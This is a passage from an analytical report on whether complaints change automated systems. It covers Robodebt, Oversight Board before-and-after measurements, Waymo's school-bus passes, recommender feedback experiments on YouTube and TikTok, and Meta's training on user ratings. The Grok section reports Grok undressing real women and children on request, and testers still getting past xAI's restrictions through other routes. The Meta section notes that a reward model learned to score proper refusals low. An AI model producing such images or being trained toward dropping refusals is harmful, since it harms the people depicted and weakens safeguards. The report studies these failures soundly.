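In December 2024 Kyrou, the new tribunal's first president, asked a separate council to investigate a systemic problem with "income apportionment", which the Administrative Review Tribunal (2024) distinguished from Robodebt's averaging. So the tribunal is using its new power to report patterns, though an agency could still receive such a report and leave its calculation unchanged. Kyrou believes the reforms would have stopped Robodebt. He concedes that the department could have avoided a ruling by the senior panel, perhaps by cancelling the debt of anyone whose case was about to reach it.

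### A study of 43 disputes

The cartoon and Robodebt are only two cases, but Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) compared 43 disputes over AI and other automated systems in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, for words such as "protest" and "lawsuit", and added cases from the news and two earlier academic studies. They considered 87 candidates and kept those in which identifiable people had made specific demands of an identifiable organisation. They stopped adding cases when new ones revealed no further kinds of challenge, response or outcome. One researcher coded every case and two others each checked half. The coders disagreed about 12 cases, mostly because the second coder had found more documents, and settled the disagreements by discussion.

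Case histories are a sensible way to find out how such disputes unfold, but they cannot show how often disputes change the system. A fault that a company quietly fixed after ten complaints would probably never reach the news, and neither would one that people complained about for years without attracting a reporter. The cartoon and Robodebt cases are also atypical. The Oversight Board chose the cartoon partly to study Meta's matching banks, and the government set up the royal commission because Robodebt had gone so badly wrong. These histories show that a system can remain unchanged after many successful appeals, and how this happens, but not whether it happens after one upheld appeal in ten or nine in ten.

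People in the 43 cases appealed to the organisation, complained to regulators, sued or protested. Those who suffered a direct loss tended to complain or go to court, while unions and employees also used strikes and boycotts, sometimes before any harm had occurred. Pi and colleagues sort the organisations' resistance into six kinds.

| Form of resistance | Example |
|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity |
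| Denying or playing down harm | An executive at a US eating disorder charity accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot |
| Restricting challenges | Arkansas argued that people had to exhaust its internal procedures before going to court over cuts to their home care |
| Defending the algorithm | Britain's prime minister called an exam-grading system "robust" |
| Withholding information | Idaho claimed that its formula for setting disability care budgets was a trade secret |
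| Conceding little, or late | Amazon appealed against a French fine for monitoring workers and continued the practice meanwhile |

The researchers coded 16 cases as an organisation abandoning a system or project and another five as technical repairs. Five of these 21 cases involved things that were not yet in use, including Apple's plan to scan photos on people's phones and a proposed data centre in Missouri. Some of the other labels are generous. Jordan's system for ranking poor households counts as repaired, although Pi and colleagues describe the adjustments as minor and critics were still calling for wider reform in 2024.

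### Giving way in single cases

Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care people on Medicaid would receive. In 2016 it cut care sharply for nearly half of them. When some of them sued, the state made exceptions for individual plaintiffs but resisted an audit or any change to the algorithm. It replaced the algorithm in 2019, after a federal court found that the state had violated due process and a state court invalidated the algorithm in a separate case.

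An organisation can save a lot of money by granting individual appeals without correcting the system. Suppose an agency's automated system miscalculates debts and wrongly demands $2,000 from each of 1,000 people, and 50 of them appeal and win. Cancelling those 50 debts costs the agency $100,000, but correcting the calculation for everyone would cost $2 million. If the agency also settles with the people who have the strongest cases, a court might never rule on the calculation.

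A settlement that covers the whole system may take years to have any effect. People in Idaho sued over the state's budget formula in 2012, and a 2017 settlement required the state to replace it. In March 2025 a court found the state's health department in contempt for the delays and appointed an official to supervise the work, which the department had still not finished in 2026.

One person's claim can change a system for everyone. Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer, Jake Moffatt, about a discount for bereaved travellers, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him. Air Canada then updated the chatbot to prevent similar mistakes. The ruling was public and correcting the chatbot was presumably cheap, while Robodebt's early challengers had neither advantage.

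### Protest, publicity and quick withdrawals

Some organisations withdrew their systems within days. In August 2020 the exam regulator in England used an algorithm that lowered nearly 40% of A-level grades, the results that decide most university places. After protests and legal threats, the government went back to grades assessed by teachers. Four months later, Stanford's hospital dropped an algorithm that had left frontline doctors out of the first round of COVID-19 vaccinations. Pi and colleagues point out that in both cases the harm was immediate, people could easily see who had caused it, and the institution had an alternative that was easy to adopt.

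The students also got their results on the same day and could compare them. Robodebt's letters reached people separately over several years, and each recipient had reason to suspect a mistake in their own records. Someone had to put the cases together before the fault in the calculation became obvious. Tribunal members and the department's lawyers were well placed to do that, but the members' rulings went unpublished and the lawyers did not act on them.

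Outside pressure can also change a system before anyone wins an individual case. Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, announced in October 2025 that it would stop offering open-ended chats to users under 18. Families had sued the company over harm to their children, including a 14-year-old's suicide, but no court had yet decided any of their claims. Because the lawsuits, press coverage and regulatory pressure came at the same time, it is hard to tell how much the families' complaints contributed.

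Public pressure can succeed whether or not the complaint is valid. New Zealand's health service ranked patients for surgery with a scoring tool that took ethnicity into account to offset existing inequalities. Politicians and others attacked the tool as discriminatory. A review found the tool ethically justifiable, but in August 2024 the health service announced it would stop using it and said clinical need should come first.

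## Before-and-after comparisons of deployed systems

Outsiders can sometimes test a system themselves, without needing an inquiry like the royal commission that established what officials had done about Robodebt. They measure the behaviour that people complained about, note when the operator says it fixed the problem, and measure again. The difference is a sound estimate of the fix's effect only if nothing else changed the behaviour between the two measurements. Even then, the comparison doesn't show whether complaints led the operator to make the fix.

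### Posts with an Iranian protest slogan

The Oversight Board's staff used a before-and-after comparison to study the slogan "marg bar Khamenei". It literally means "death to Khamenei", but Iranian protesters use it to mean "down with Khamenei". Meta had treated it as a threat. On 23 January 2023, two weeks after the Board ruled against Meta, the company told its reviewers to allow the slogan in the context of the protests. According to Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Involving a Cartoon Depicting Iran’s Supreme Leader*, the company also searched for past penalties to reverse. The Board also asked how many posts Meta had restored, but Meta did not provide a figure.

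In an annex to the Oversight Board's *Q1 2023 transparency report*, the staff explain how they looked for restored posts in public data. In October 2022, a consultancy called Memetica had used CrowdTangle to collect public posts containing the slogan from 17 July to 17 October that year. After Meta changed its guidance, the staff searched again for posts from the same three months. (The annex dates this second search to May 2022, before any of the posts existed, which is presumably an error for May 2023.) Because both searches covered the same dates, new protests could not raise the second count. Meta might have removed and then restored a post that appeared only in the second search.

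| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in the first search | 504 | 94 |
| Dropped, because the group or account was missing from the second search | −22 | −10 |
| Posts left for comparison | 482 | 84 |
| Found only in the first search | −14 | 0 |
| Found only in the second search | +20 | +18 |
| Posts in the second search | 488 | 102 |

The staff used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to compare each group's or account's count in the two searches. This test ranks the changes by size and checks whether the rises outweigh the falls by more than chance would explain. On Instagram the p-value was 0.002, so chance alone would produce a result this lopsided about twice in 1,000 tries. Facebook, where the original complaint came from, showed no sign of a systematic change, with a p-value of 0.93.

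The Board put the Instagram rise at 28.75%, which does not match its own totals. An increase from 94 posts to 102 is 8.5%, and from 84 to 102 is 21.4%. An increase from 80 posts to 103 would be 28.75%, but neither number appears in the data. The figure may be some kind of average across accounts, but the annex does not explain it. Shiffman and colleagues, who repeat the test in their paper, give "nearly 30 percent" without showing a calculation.

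The dropped accounts are a bigger problem. The staff excluded ten accounts that had lost posts because they could not tell why the posts had gone, and users may have deleted the posts themselves. But the totals imply that 12 of the 43 Instagram accounts in the second search were absent from the first, and the staff seem to have kept those, although some may have appeared only because CrowdTangle had started tracking them. After the exclusions, no Instagram account showed a fall, so the test was almost bound to find a rise. With the ten accounts included, there were 18 gains and 10 losses. Even if every gained post came from a different account, 28 coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven nearly one time in five.

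The staff warned in the annex that they could not confidently attribute the rise solely to restored posts. The Board's later statements were less careful. Its news post about the report, also titled *Q1 2023 Transparency Report*, called the rise "highly likely to be caused by Meta implementing our recommendation". The Oversight Board's *2023 Annual Report* (2024) said that Instagram posts using the slogan had "increased by nearly 30%", wording that suggests people had begun using it more. The Board's five-year review said that Meta's reversal had "led to a 29% increase". Neither the annual report nor the review mentions that the test detected no change on Facebook, although Meta's *Empowering Political Speech During Protests* does.

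### Posts containing "shaheed"

The Oversight Board's other measurement covers far more posts but has a weaker design. Meta used to remove posts that applied the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely translated as "martyr", to anyone on its list of dangerous individuals. It ended this blanket ban in 2024 on the Board's advice. The Board then counted posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views. The daily number was 19.5% higher from October 2024 to April 2025 than from March to August 2024. The Board counted 31,498 such posts across the two periods, which works out to about 72 a day before the change and 86 a day after it.

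Unlike the Iranian test, this one compares different posts from different months, so anything that led people to write or read more about the dead could have raised the count. In October 2024 Israel killed Yahya Sinwar, the leader of Hamas, and that autumn it was fighting a full-scale war in Lebanon. The earlier months were violent too, and included the killing of Sinwar's predecessor, so it is hard to guess how much of the rise came from the news. The Oversight Board named Gaza and Sudan as places where the old rule may have censored people commenting on the violence.

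Meta was also changing other things. In January 2025 it began recommending more political content, which could push more posts past 50,000 views regardless of the rule on "shaheed". *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2025) describes wider work to reduce mistaken removals in the first half of 2025.

Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* presents the 19.5% figure as the impact of the new rule, but it could be much higher or lower than the rule's real effect. The rule probably did keep some posts up, because Meta had said that "shaheed" led to more removals than any other word or phrase.

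### Waymo and school buses in Austin

A school district in Austin, Texas, used its own equipment to count how often a fault occurred before and after a company said it had fixed the problem. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. School Transportation News reports that the district installed cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch vehicles that fail to stop.

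In September 2025 a driverless Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Atlanta. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an evaluation the next month. The Atlanta incident also prompted Austin's school district to check its own camera footage. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, no bus driver had reported a Waymo car, but the cameras had recorded a series of illegal passes.

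The district complained to Waymo, which replied on 5 November that software updates were in place. On 20 November, Austin ISD (2025) wrote to the company that five more cars had passed buses since then, one while a student was still in the road. It demanded that Waymo stop operating during the hours when children travel to and from school. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused but announced a voluntary recall on 5 December. The company said its recent software fixes were sufficient.

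The comparison depends on which date is used for the fix. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update, it returned to a known earlier version, but Waymo released its fix in stages. Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished updating every affected car on 17 November. The recall it filed on 10 December covered the same update, so passes recorded between those dates count against the finished fix, but the five in early November don't because they happened before the rollout was complete.

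| Period | Illegal passes by Waymo cars | Per week |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August to 14 November 2025 | 19 | 1.5 |
| 15 November 2025 to 14 January 2026 | 6 | 0.7 |

The first row comes from FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. The second row combines figures from two sources. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports the five further passes that the district had counted by 12 January, and federal investigators list one on 14 January.

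The weekly rate halved, but schools were closed for about three of the nine weeks in the second period. In the remaining weeks, the rate was about one a week. At the old rate, the cameras would have recorded eight or nine passes in that time, and chance alone would produce six or fewer about a quarter of the time. The update therefore did not eliminate the problem, but the counts are too small to show whether it helped.

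Waymo told reporters in January that it had seen "material improvement in our performance since our software update", according to The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin*. It also said that its cars did better around school buses than human drivers. By then, the school district had issued more than 7,000 violations to drivers of all kinds, compared with 24 to Waymo. Waymo cars make up only a small part of Austin's traffic, so testing the comparison with human drivers would require knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered.

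A district police official made a different comparison, noting that about 98% of people who received a violation in the first semester did not receive a second. This comparison, which implies that people learn from a penalty and Waymo did not, doesn't account for how often each meets a stopped bus. One person meets few in a semester and might well avoid a second violation without learning anything, whereas Waymo's software drives a whole fleet and meets far more.

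New driving software might not have prevented one of the January passes, which the National Transportation Safety Board describes in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on. Five cars driven by people also passed the bus. The district's cameras recorded the Waymo pass as another violation, which is the right way to count for measuring children's safety, but engineers would also need to know that the assistant made the mistake.

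In November 2026 NHTSA closed its evaluation and opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The regulator said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The fix may still have reduced the rate of incidents, because the period after it was longer. Schools were open for about 13 weeks between the start of term and 17 November 2025, and for roughly 35 weeks in the year after that. If NHTSA counted incidents over that whole time, more than half would fall after the fix even if the weekly rate had halved. The public filing does not give the total number of incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

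Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. At the old rate, its cars would have made about 30 illegal passes in the school weeks since then, so this is strong evidence of improvement if the claim holds for Austin and the cars kept running at school hours. The improvement would have come months after the November update, so a later change to the software or to remote assistance might have caused it. NHTSA's query into whether the recall was adequate remains open.

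### Tests of Grok's restrictions

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, can generate and edit images. In early January 2026, people used it to undress real people in pictures, mostly women but also some children, in its public replies on the social network X. Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reports that at the peak they did this thousands of times an hour.

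After an international outcry, xAI limited image generation on X to paying users on 9 January but left it free in the separate Grok app (Bloomberg, 2026, *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content*). Five days later, X announced new restrictions to stop Grok from undressing real people in images (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). Reuters reports that these blocked sexualised images in Grok's public posts on X and added limits where such content is illegal.

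Several groups tested the restrictions within weeks. The Verge found that people in the UK could still undress images of real women through X's apps and website, according to TechSpot. The nonprofit AI Forensics could still produce nudity on Grok's own website that Grok refused to produce on X. According to WIRED's *Elon Musk’s Grok ‘Undressing’ Problem Isn’t Fixed*, journalists got similar results there, although some users complained that they could no longer make the images they used to. Reuters reporters also obtained sexualised images after the restrictions took effect.

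A single successful attempt shows that a safeguard can fail, so these tests disprove any claim that X had stopped the problem. They do not show how much the problem had shrunk, because the earlier figure of thousands an hour counts what users did, while the tests record what Grok would still do when asked. Euronews (2026) reports that most of the user-generated Grok content that AI Forensics analysed in mid-January showed nudity or sexual activity. That share does not measure the original complaint either, because it can include images of invented people.

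Counting images on X before and after the restrictions would also have been misleading. The paywall of 9 January would reduce the number of images even if Grok accepted every request from a subscriber, and users turned away on X could go to the app or the website. A better test would send the same set of requests through each route, in several countries, before and after every announced change. Nobody appears to have published one. The Philippines and Malaysia lifted their blocks on Grok in response to the announcement, without waiting for such evidence. The British media regulator Ofcom welcomed the restrictions but kept its investigation open.

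### Adding a comparison series

A comparison series is a second set of measurements, taken over the same period, of something the fix should not affect. It helps researchers estimate what would have happened without the fix. For "shaheed", it could be the number of widely viewed posts containing an ordinary Arabic word for "killed", which the old rule did not restrict. Suppose those posts became 15% more common between the two periods. The news and Meta's other changes would then account for a rise from 72 "shaheed" posts a day to about 83, and the new rule would account for only about three of the extra 14.

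The same method can adjust for exposure, meaning how often the system has a chance to go wrong. Suppose a bus district records these illegal passes, with a school holiday in the second period:

| | Eight weeks before the update | Eight weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis | 12 | 6 |
| Human drivers | 800 | 400 |

The robotaxi count halved, but so did the count for human drivers, whose cars received no update. The number of robotaxi passes to expect without the update is:

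**expected passes = 12 × (400 ÷ 800) = 6**

The cameras recorded exactly six, so there is no sign that the update helped. If the human count had stayed at 800, the expected number would have been 12, and the update could plausibly have prevented the other six.

This adjustment works only for changes that affect both human drivers and robotaxis. Both meet fewer stopped buses during a holiday, but only robotaxis meet more when their company doubles its fleet. If the company in the example had doubled its fleet between the two periods, the expected number would be 12 again, and six would mean that the update had halved the rate. The Austin district already has the human counts from its cameras, but it would need Waymo's records to know how many of the company's cars were on the road at school hours.

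A comparison series helps less when complaints peak during a bad spell that would have ended anyway. Suppose a system makes 9, 11, 8 and then 16 mistakes in four successive months. The fourth month brings many complaints, the operator announces a fix, and the system makes 10 mistakes the next month. That is 38% fewer than in the month of the complaints, but only 9% fewer than the average of 11 for all four earlier months. A comparison series would not show that the bad spell was ending anyway unless it happened to peak in the same month.

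Before-and-after comparisons are more reliable with a longer record from before the complaints, but outsiders rarely have one because they start measuring only after something has gone wrong. Austin could count incidents from the first day of term because its cameras were already recording every vehicle that passed a bus. Nobody had a similar record of Grok's answers to a fixed set of requests.

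## Experiments that press the feedback button and record what follows

If a system treats each user separately, as recommender systems do, outsiders can make a fair comparison without a long record of its earlier behavior. YouTube and TikTok choose videos for an account largely from what that account has watched, liked and rejected. Researchers can reject videos on some accounts but not others, and compare what each is shown next. Pressing "Not interested" is a much smaller complaint than an appeal, but researchers can repeat it thousands of times and randomly choose which accounts press the button.

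### Mozilla's button on YouTube

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, ran a large experiment of this kind from December 2021 to June 2022. *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) reports the results from 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension. Mozilla randomly assigned each volunteer to one of six equally likely groups, according to its *Quantitative study*. Five groups saw a new "Stop Recommending" button on every YouTube video. In four of them, pressing the button secretly sent one of YouTube's own feedback signals: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or an instruction to remove the video from the watch history. The button did nothing in the fifth group, and the sixth group had no button.

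The volunteers rejected 30,314 videos. Mozilla paired each one with the videos that YouTube later recommended to the same person, and called a recommendation bad if it was too similar to the rejected video. In one example from Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, a volunteer rejected a list of the scariest twist endings in horror films, and YouTube then suggested a list of the scariest opening scenes. Research assistants judged 44,434 of the about 163 million pairs, and Mozilla trained a model on their judgments to estimate the similarity of the rest.

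Mozilla's *Does this button work?* compares each signal with an inactive button. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of bad recommendations, removal from the watch history 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%. These percentages come from the pairs that the assistants judged, which contained far more bad recommendations than usual. Mozilla used a model to estimate that about 2.3% of all recommendations to the group with the inactive button were bad. If the signals prevented the same share of bad recommendations across the full set, "Don't recommend channel" would cut them from 23 in every thousand recommendations to 13, and "Not interested" to about 20.

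YouTube objected that its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers, according to the Washington Examiner's *YouTube 'dislike' button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds*. That is a fair criticism of how Mozilla defined failure. Someone who rejects one horror list may only want that video or channel gone, and Mozilla acknowledged that a single press need not suppress a whole topic. "Don't recommend channel" did better when judged by whether it blocked the channel, since the rejected channel's share of recommendations fell from 0.4% to 0.1%. But Mozilla applied the same definition to every group, so the objection doesn't explain the differences between them.

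Tubefilter (2022) pointed out that people who install such an extension may not be typical users, and that Firefox competes with Google's Chrome. Random assignment makes the groups comparable to each other, but the buttons' effect might be larger or smaller for the general public.

### Scripted accounts on YouTube

In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) used sock puppets instead of volunteers. These are scripted accounts that imitate users and record what the system shows them. In August 2022, 139 sock puppets each watched 40 videos on one of four subjects: the alt-right, criticism of religion, left-wing politics or right-wing politics. Each then tried to get rid of the subject by repeating one action 40 times. For instance, accounts assigned to "Not interested" loaded the homepage, pressed that button on the first video from a channel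 on their subject, and refreshed the page. If they found no such video, they only refreshed.

The "Not interested" button worked best, reducing unwanted videos across the four subjects from 57 of 200 homepage recommendations to 7. On the accounts that only refreshed the page, unwanted videos rose from 52 to 68. The table lists the average reductions beside Mozilla's results.

| Control | Bad recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Fall in the subject's share of the homepage (Liu and colleagues) |
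|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike | 12% | 45% for videos already watched, 30% for recommended ones |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |

"Don't recommend channel" again worked on the channels that the accounts had rejected, which supplied almost none of the remaining unwanted videos. Other channels on the same subject still filled 16% to 24% of the homepage. "Not interested" also removed videos from channels that the accounts had never rejected, which seems to conflict with YouTube's statement that its controls do not filter out topics.

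### Why the two YouTube studies disagree

The number of presses might explain why "Not interested" came last in one study and first in the other. A change at YouTube probably does not, because the two teams collected their data within months of each other. The 6,147 Mozilla volunteers who rejected at least one video averaged about five rejections each, on any subject. A scripted account could press the button up to 40 times in a few hours, always on the same subject. YouTube may need several rejections before it infers that someone dislikes a subject and not just a video. Neither study varied the number of presses, so this explanation remains a guess.

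Unlike the scripted accounts, which only followed their instructions, Mozilla's volunteers also went on using YouTube normally. Liu and colleagues note that the volunteers could watch videos similar to the ones they had rejected, or press YouTube's own buttons as well as Mozilla's. Volunteers whose Mozilla button did nothing could therefore still send YouTube real feedback, which would make the other groups' buttons look less effective.

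The studies also measured different pages. Mozilla counted recommendations on the homepage and in the sidebar beside a playing video, and found the controls worked somewhat better on the homepage. The 88% reduction applies only to the homepage. Liu and colleagues found no significant effect in the sidebar for any control, but they checked it beside a video on the unwanted subject, where related suggestions are unsurprising.

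Finally, Mozilla checked whether recommended videos resembled one the volunteer had rejected, while Liu and colleagues counted every video from channels on a subject. A volunteer who rejected one news clip about Ukraine might have welcomed the next, but Mozilla would have counted the second clip as a failure of the button. Mozilla's experiment is the better guide to what an occasional press does for an ordinary user, while the scripted accounts used by Liu and colleagues show what the button can do for someone unusually persistent.

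### Cloned accounts on TikTok

TikTok's main feed, the "For You" page, shows one video after another and relies heavily on how long people watch. Researchers at Northeastern University wanted to investigate complaints that the "Not interested" button did not remember users' preferences (Northeastern University, 2026). *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes their experiment, which ran TikTok's app on simulated Android phones.

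The study's main innovation was a way to copy an account's history. The researchers recorded the data the app sent to TikTok about what one account had watched, altered it to look as if it came from a new account, and sent it again. To test the method, they made four copies of an account that had watched cooking videos and requested the next 200 videos for each. The copies received about as many cooking videos as the original, and many more than accounts with no history. Researchers can therefore start several accounts with the same history and have each respond differently to the same kind of video.

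The experiment covered cooking, fitness and sports betting, with five runs for each. Every run had three phases of 200 videos:

1. An account searched for the topic, watched 25 of the results, then went through its feed, watching everything on the topic and skipping the rest.
2. Four copies of that account tried to get rid of the topic. Two skipped its videos, and two watched them and then pressed "Not interested".
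3. One account from each pair went back to watching the topic, while the other continued as before.

TikTok adapted quickly to each account's interest. By the end of the first phase, that topic made up 44.5% of the feed on cooking and sports betting accounts and 38% on fitness accounts. On accounts that skipped everything, cooking made up 8.5% of the feed and the other topics 1.5% each.

Kaplan and colleagues first tested the signals on cooking alone, with two copied accounts for each kind of behaviour.

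| What the accounts did with cooking videos | Cooking videos in the next 200 |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Pressed "Not interested" | 4.75% |

Skipping roughly halved the amount of cooking content, and "Not interested" cut it by 84%, to a level the researchers could not distinguish from what accounts with no interest in cooking saw. The true shares are probably a little higher in every row, because the language model that sorted the videos missed about a fifth of the cooking videos.

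In the main experiment, pressing "Not interested" and skipping videos both reduced the unwanted topic. Pressing the button reduced it more than skipping in ten of the 15 runs, and the other five showed no clear difference. The accounts that pressed the button had watched each video first, which TikTok normally treats as a sign of interest, so someone who presses it immediately might get a stronger effect.

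### Going back to an unwanted topic

In the third phase, Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse when the account that had gone back to watching the topic received significantly more of it than the account that kept rejecting it.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

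The button's effect therefore lasted better than the effect of skipping, though five runs per topic are too few to estimate a precise rate. The test could also miss a moderate return of the topic. If the account that kept pressing the button saw 10 videos on the topic out of 200, the other account had to see about 25 to count as a relapse. An account that was shown few videos on the topic also had few chances to show renewed interest by watching them.

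In the experiment, the accounts that stopped pressing the button also watched every video they came across on the unwanted topic. No account stopped pressing and kept ignoring the topic, so it is unclear how long the button's effect lasts for someone who does that. Northeastern University's summary goes further than the experiment when it says that unwanted topics may return within minutes after users stop pressing the button.

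Whether a relapse is a fault depends on the user. A person who watches every cooking video has probably changed their mind, and the feed should adjust. Someone trying to give up gambling may watch a few betting videos in a weak moment, and would be better off if TikTok gave more weight to the earlier request.

### Effects that users may not notice

In Mozilla's survey, 39.3% of respondents felt that YouTube's controls had not affected their recommendations at all, according to DataEthics. Mozilla says of such users on its website, "They're right", but its own experiment found that every control prevented some bad recommendations.

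Kaplan and colleagues handle this better. They write that their results do not contradict users who saw no improvement, because an effect can be statistically significant and still fall short of what people expect. Even after the 84% reduction, about one in every 21 videos in the feed was a cooking video. A user who expected none would see nine or ten in the next 200 and might reasonably think the button was broken.

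Statistical significance only means that chance is an unlikely explanation for a difference. In the cooking test, a fall from 30.5% to 22% would also have been significant, but the user would still have seen 44 cooking videos in 200.

People's expectations also depend on what they think a button is for. Liu and colleagues surveyed 300 American adults and found that those who had used "Don't recommend channel" against unwanted videos rated it 4.1 out of 5 for effectiveness, compared with 3.4 for "Not interested". In their tests with scripted accounts, "Not interested" had worked better. Users can more easily notice that a channel has gone than that a subject has gradually become rarer.

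Some users also skip posts deliberately to influence what they see next. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, interviewed 34 users of platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and many of them did this. On TikTok, skipping would probably have some effect, but usually less than pressing the feedback button.

### How quickly the findings expire

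Platforms change their recommender systems often, so these results may not hold for long. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) repeated earlier sock-puppet studies in early 2025, more than three and a half years after the main one. The earlier studies had found that following a creator influenced the feed most, but in the new tests, watching a video for longer had the strongest effect. The average similarity between the feeds of accounts that behaved identically had also fallen from 35% to 10%.

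Some of the difference may come from the method. When the researchers requested their accounts' data under EU privacy law, most of the likes and follows made through TikTok's website were missing, so the recommender may never have counted them. TikTok banned five of the accounts during the study and 15 afterwards. The gap between feeds in different countries was also large under a strict measure of similarity but much smaller under a looser one.

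Mosnar and colleagues did not test "Not interested", and two sets of measurements taken years apart cannot show when the change happened. Their study is still a good reason to treat the YouTube experiments, now more than four years old, as historical evidence. Kaplan and colleagues avoided the problem with TikTok's website by using the app, but they also measured the system only once.

Scripted accounts also behave differently from people. Those in the TikTok experiment never liked, shared or commented on a video, and did not develop a new interest to replace the old one. A person who gives up cooking videos for football might see the cooking videos disappear faster. But few people would reject unwanted videos as consistently as a script does.

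### Other people's feeds

These studies are good evidence that pressing a button changes what the platform later recommends to that account, because the accounts differed only by chance or by design. This goes further than an individual correction, since it affects videos the user has not yet seen. But the platform may have updated only what it stores about that user, and may still recommend the rejected videos to everyone else.

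The benefit would then reach only people who use the controls. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) analysed data from Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, and found that about 29% of sampled users gave negative feedback on at least one video in a month. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, 44% of respondents had not known that YouTube's "Not interested" button existed. TikTok puts its version in the "Share" menu or behind a long press. A more visible button can increase use. In Mozilla's experiment, excluding the heaviest users, volunteers who saw the extra button gave feedback about twice as often as those who did not.

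Comparing accounts cannot show whether rejections also change what other people see, because a video that YouTube demoted for everyone would become rarer on both sets of accounts. Researchers try to avoid such effects because they could harm the people who make the videos, so Liu and colleagues cleared their accounts' activity after each run. To test for the wider effect, researchers would have to choose videos at random, reject them from many accounts, and check whether they became rarer on accounts that had taken no part. Field experiments that assign complaints to regulators at random have a similar design. Whether feedback changes what other people see matters even more for chatbots, because a company may use one person's ratings to train a model that everyone shares.

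Platforms can run much larger tests on real users. According to a sealed document first reported by Bloomberg and described in *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026), TikTok withheld a safety change from 10% of its American users to measure engagement. *TikTok Gave Kids Fake 'Placebo' Safety Buttons in Twisted Tests* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports on a New York lawsuit alleging that TikTok also gave some minors safety features that did not work. TikTok disputes the allegations. Mozilla's inactive button served a similar purpose, but its users had volunteered for a study.

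Operators also publish some results. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a recommender that shows users a readable list of their interests and lets them correct it. On average, users received a matching video the same day for 79.6% of the interests they added. That figure alone does not measure the effect of adding an interest, because some of those videos would have appeared anyway.

*Shape Your Feed* (2026) compares the feed already in use with one that people can steer through conversation. People gave less negative feedback under the new system, which suggests that it filtered out more of what they disliked. In a separate test of only the system's "pills", small buttons for steering the feed, clicks on the controls rose by 3.3%, but the quality of the feed did not improve significantly.

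## User ratings as training data for chatbots

When a company trains a shared chatbot on ratings, outsiders can't measure the effect by comparing accounts, because every account gets the retrained model. The company can measure it by training one model with the ratings and another without them. Meta has published the results of such a test.

### From a thumbs-up to a new model

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), a team at Meta, describe the whole process in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They used the heart emoji that people can attach to an answer from the Meta AI chatbot, but a thumbs-up or thumbs-down can go through the same steps:

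1. The company collects conversations and records which answers users rated. About 0.1% of Meta AI's messages received a heart.
2. It filters and balances these records. Meta's team used a million examples and made sure that a tenth of them had hearts. A model trained on the raw data could be right 99.9% of the time by never predicting a heart.
3. It trains a reward model, a separate model that reads a conversation and estimates how likely the user is to give the latest answer a heart. The reward model can then score answers that nobody has rated.
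4. It trains the chatbot to give answers that score higher. Meta's chatbot wrote four answers to each prompt, and training made it more likely to write answers like the highest-scoring one. Other reward models scored helpfulness and safety, and the team decided how much weight each score carried.
5. It runs an A/B test, in which some randomly chosen users get the new model and the rest keep the old one.
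6. It looks at the results and decides whether to release the new model to everyone.

A rating can lose its influence at any step. For example, the filter may discard it, or the company may give ratings too little weight to matter. The reward model may also learn to score answers wrongly. Meta's reward model sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals because users rarely give refusals a heart. Han and colleagues tried to filter out such examples, but this barely helped, so they relied on the safety score to counteract the problem.

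Companies can also use ratings to choose between finished models. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the share of answers that got hearts. The team suggests using these scores, alongside other checks, to block releases that users would like less.

### What companies disclose about ratings

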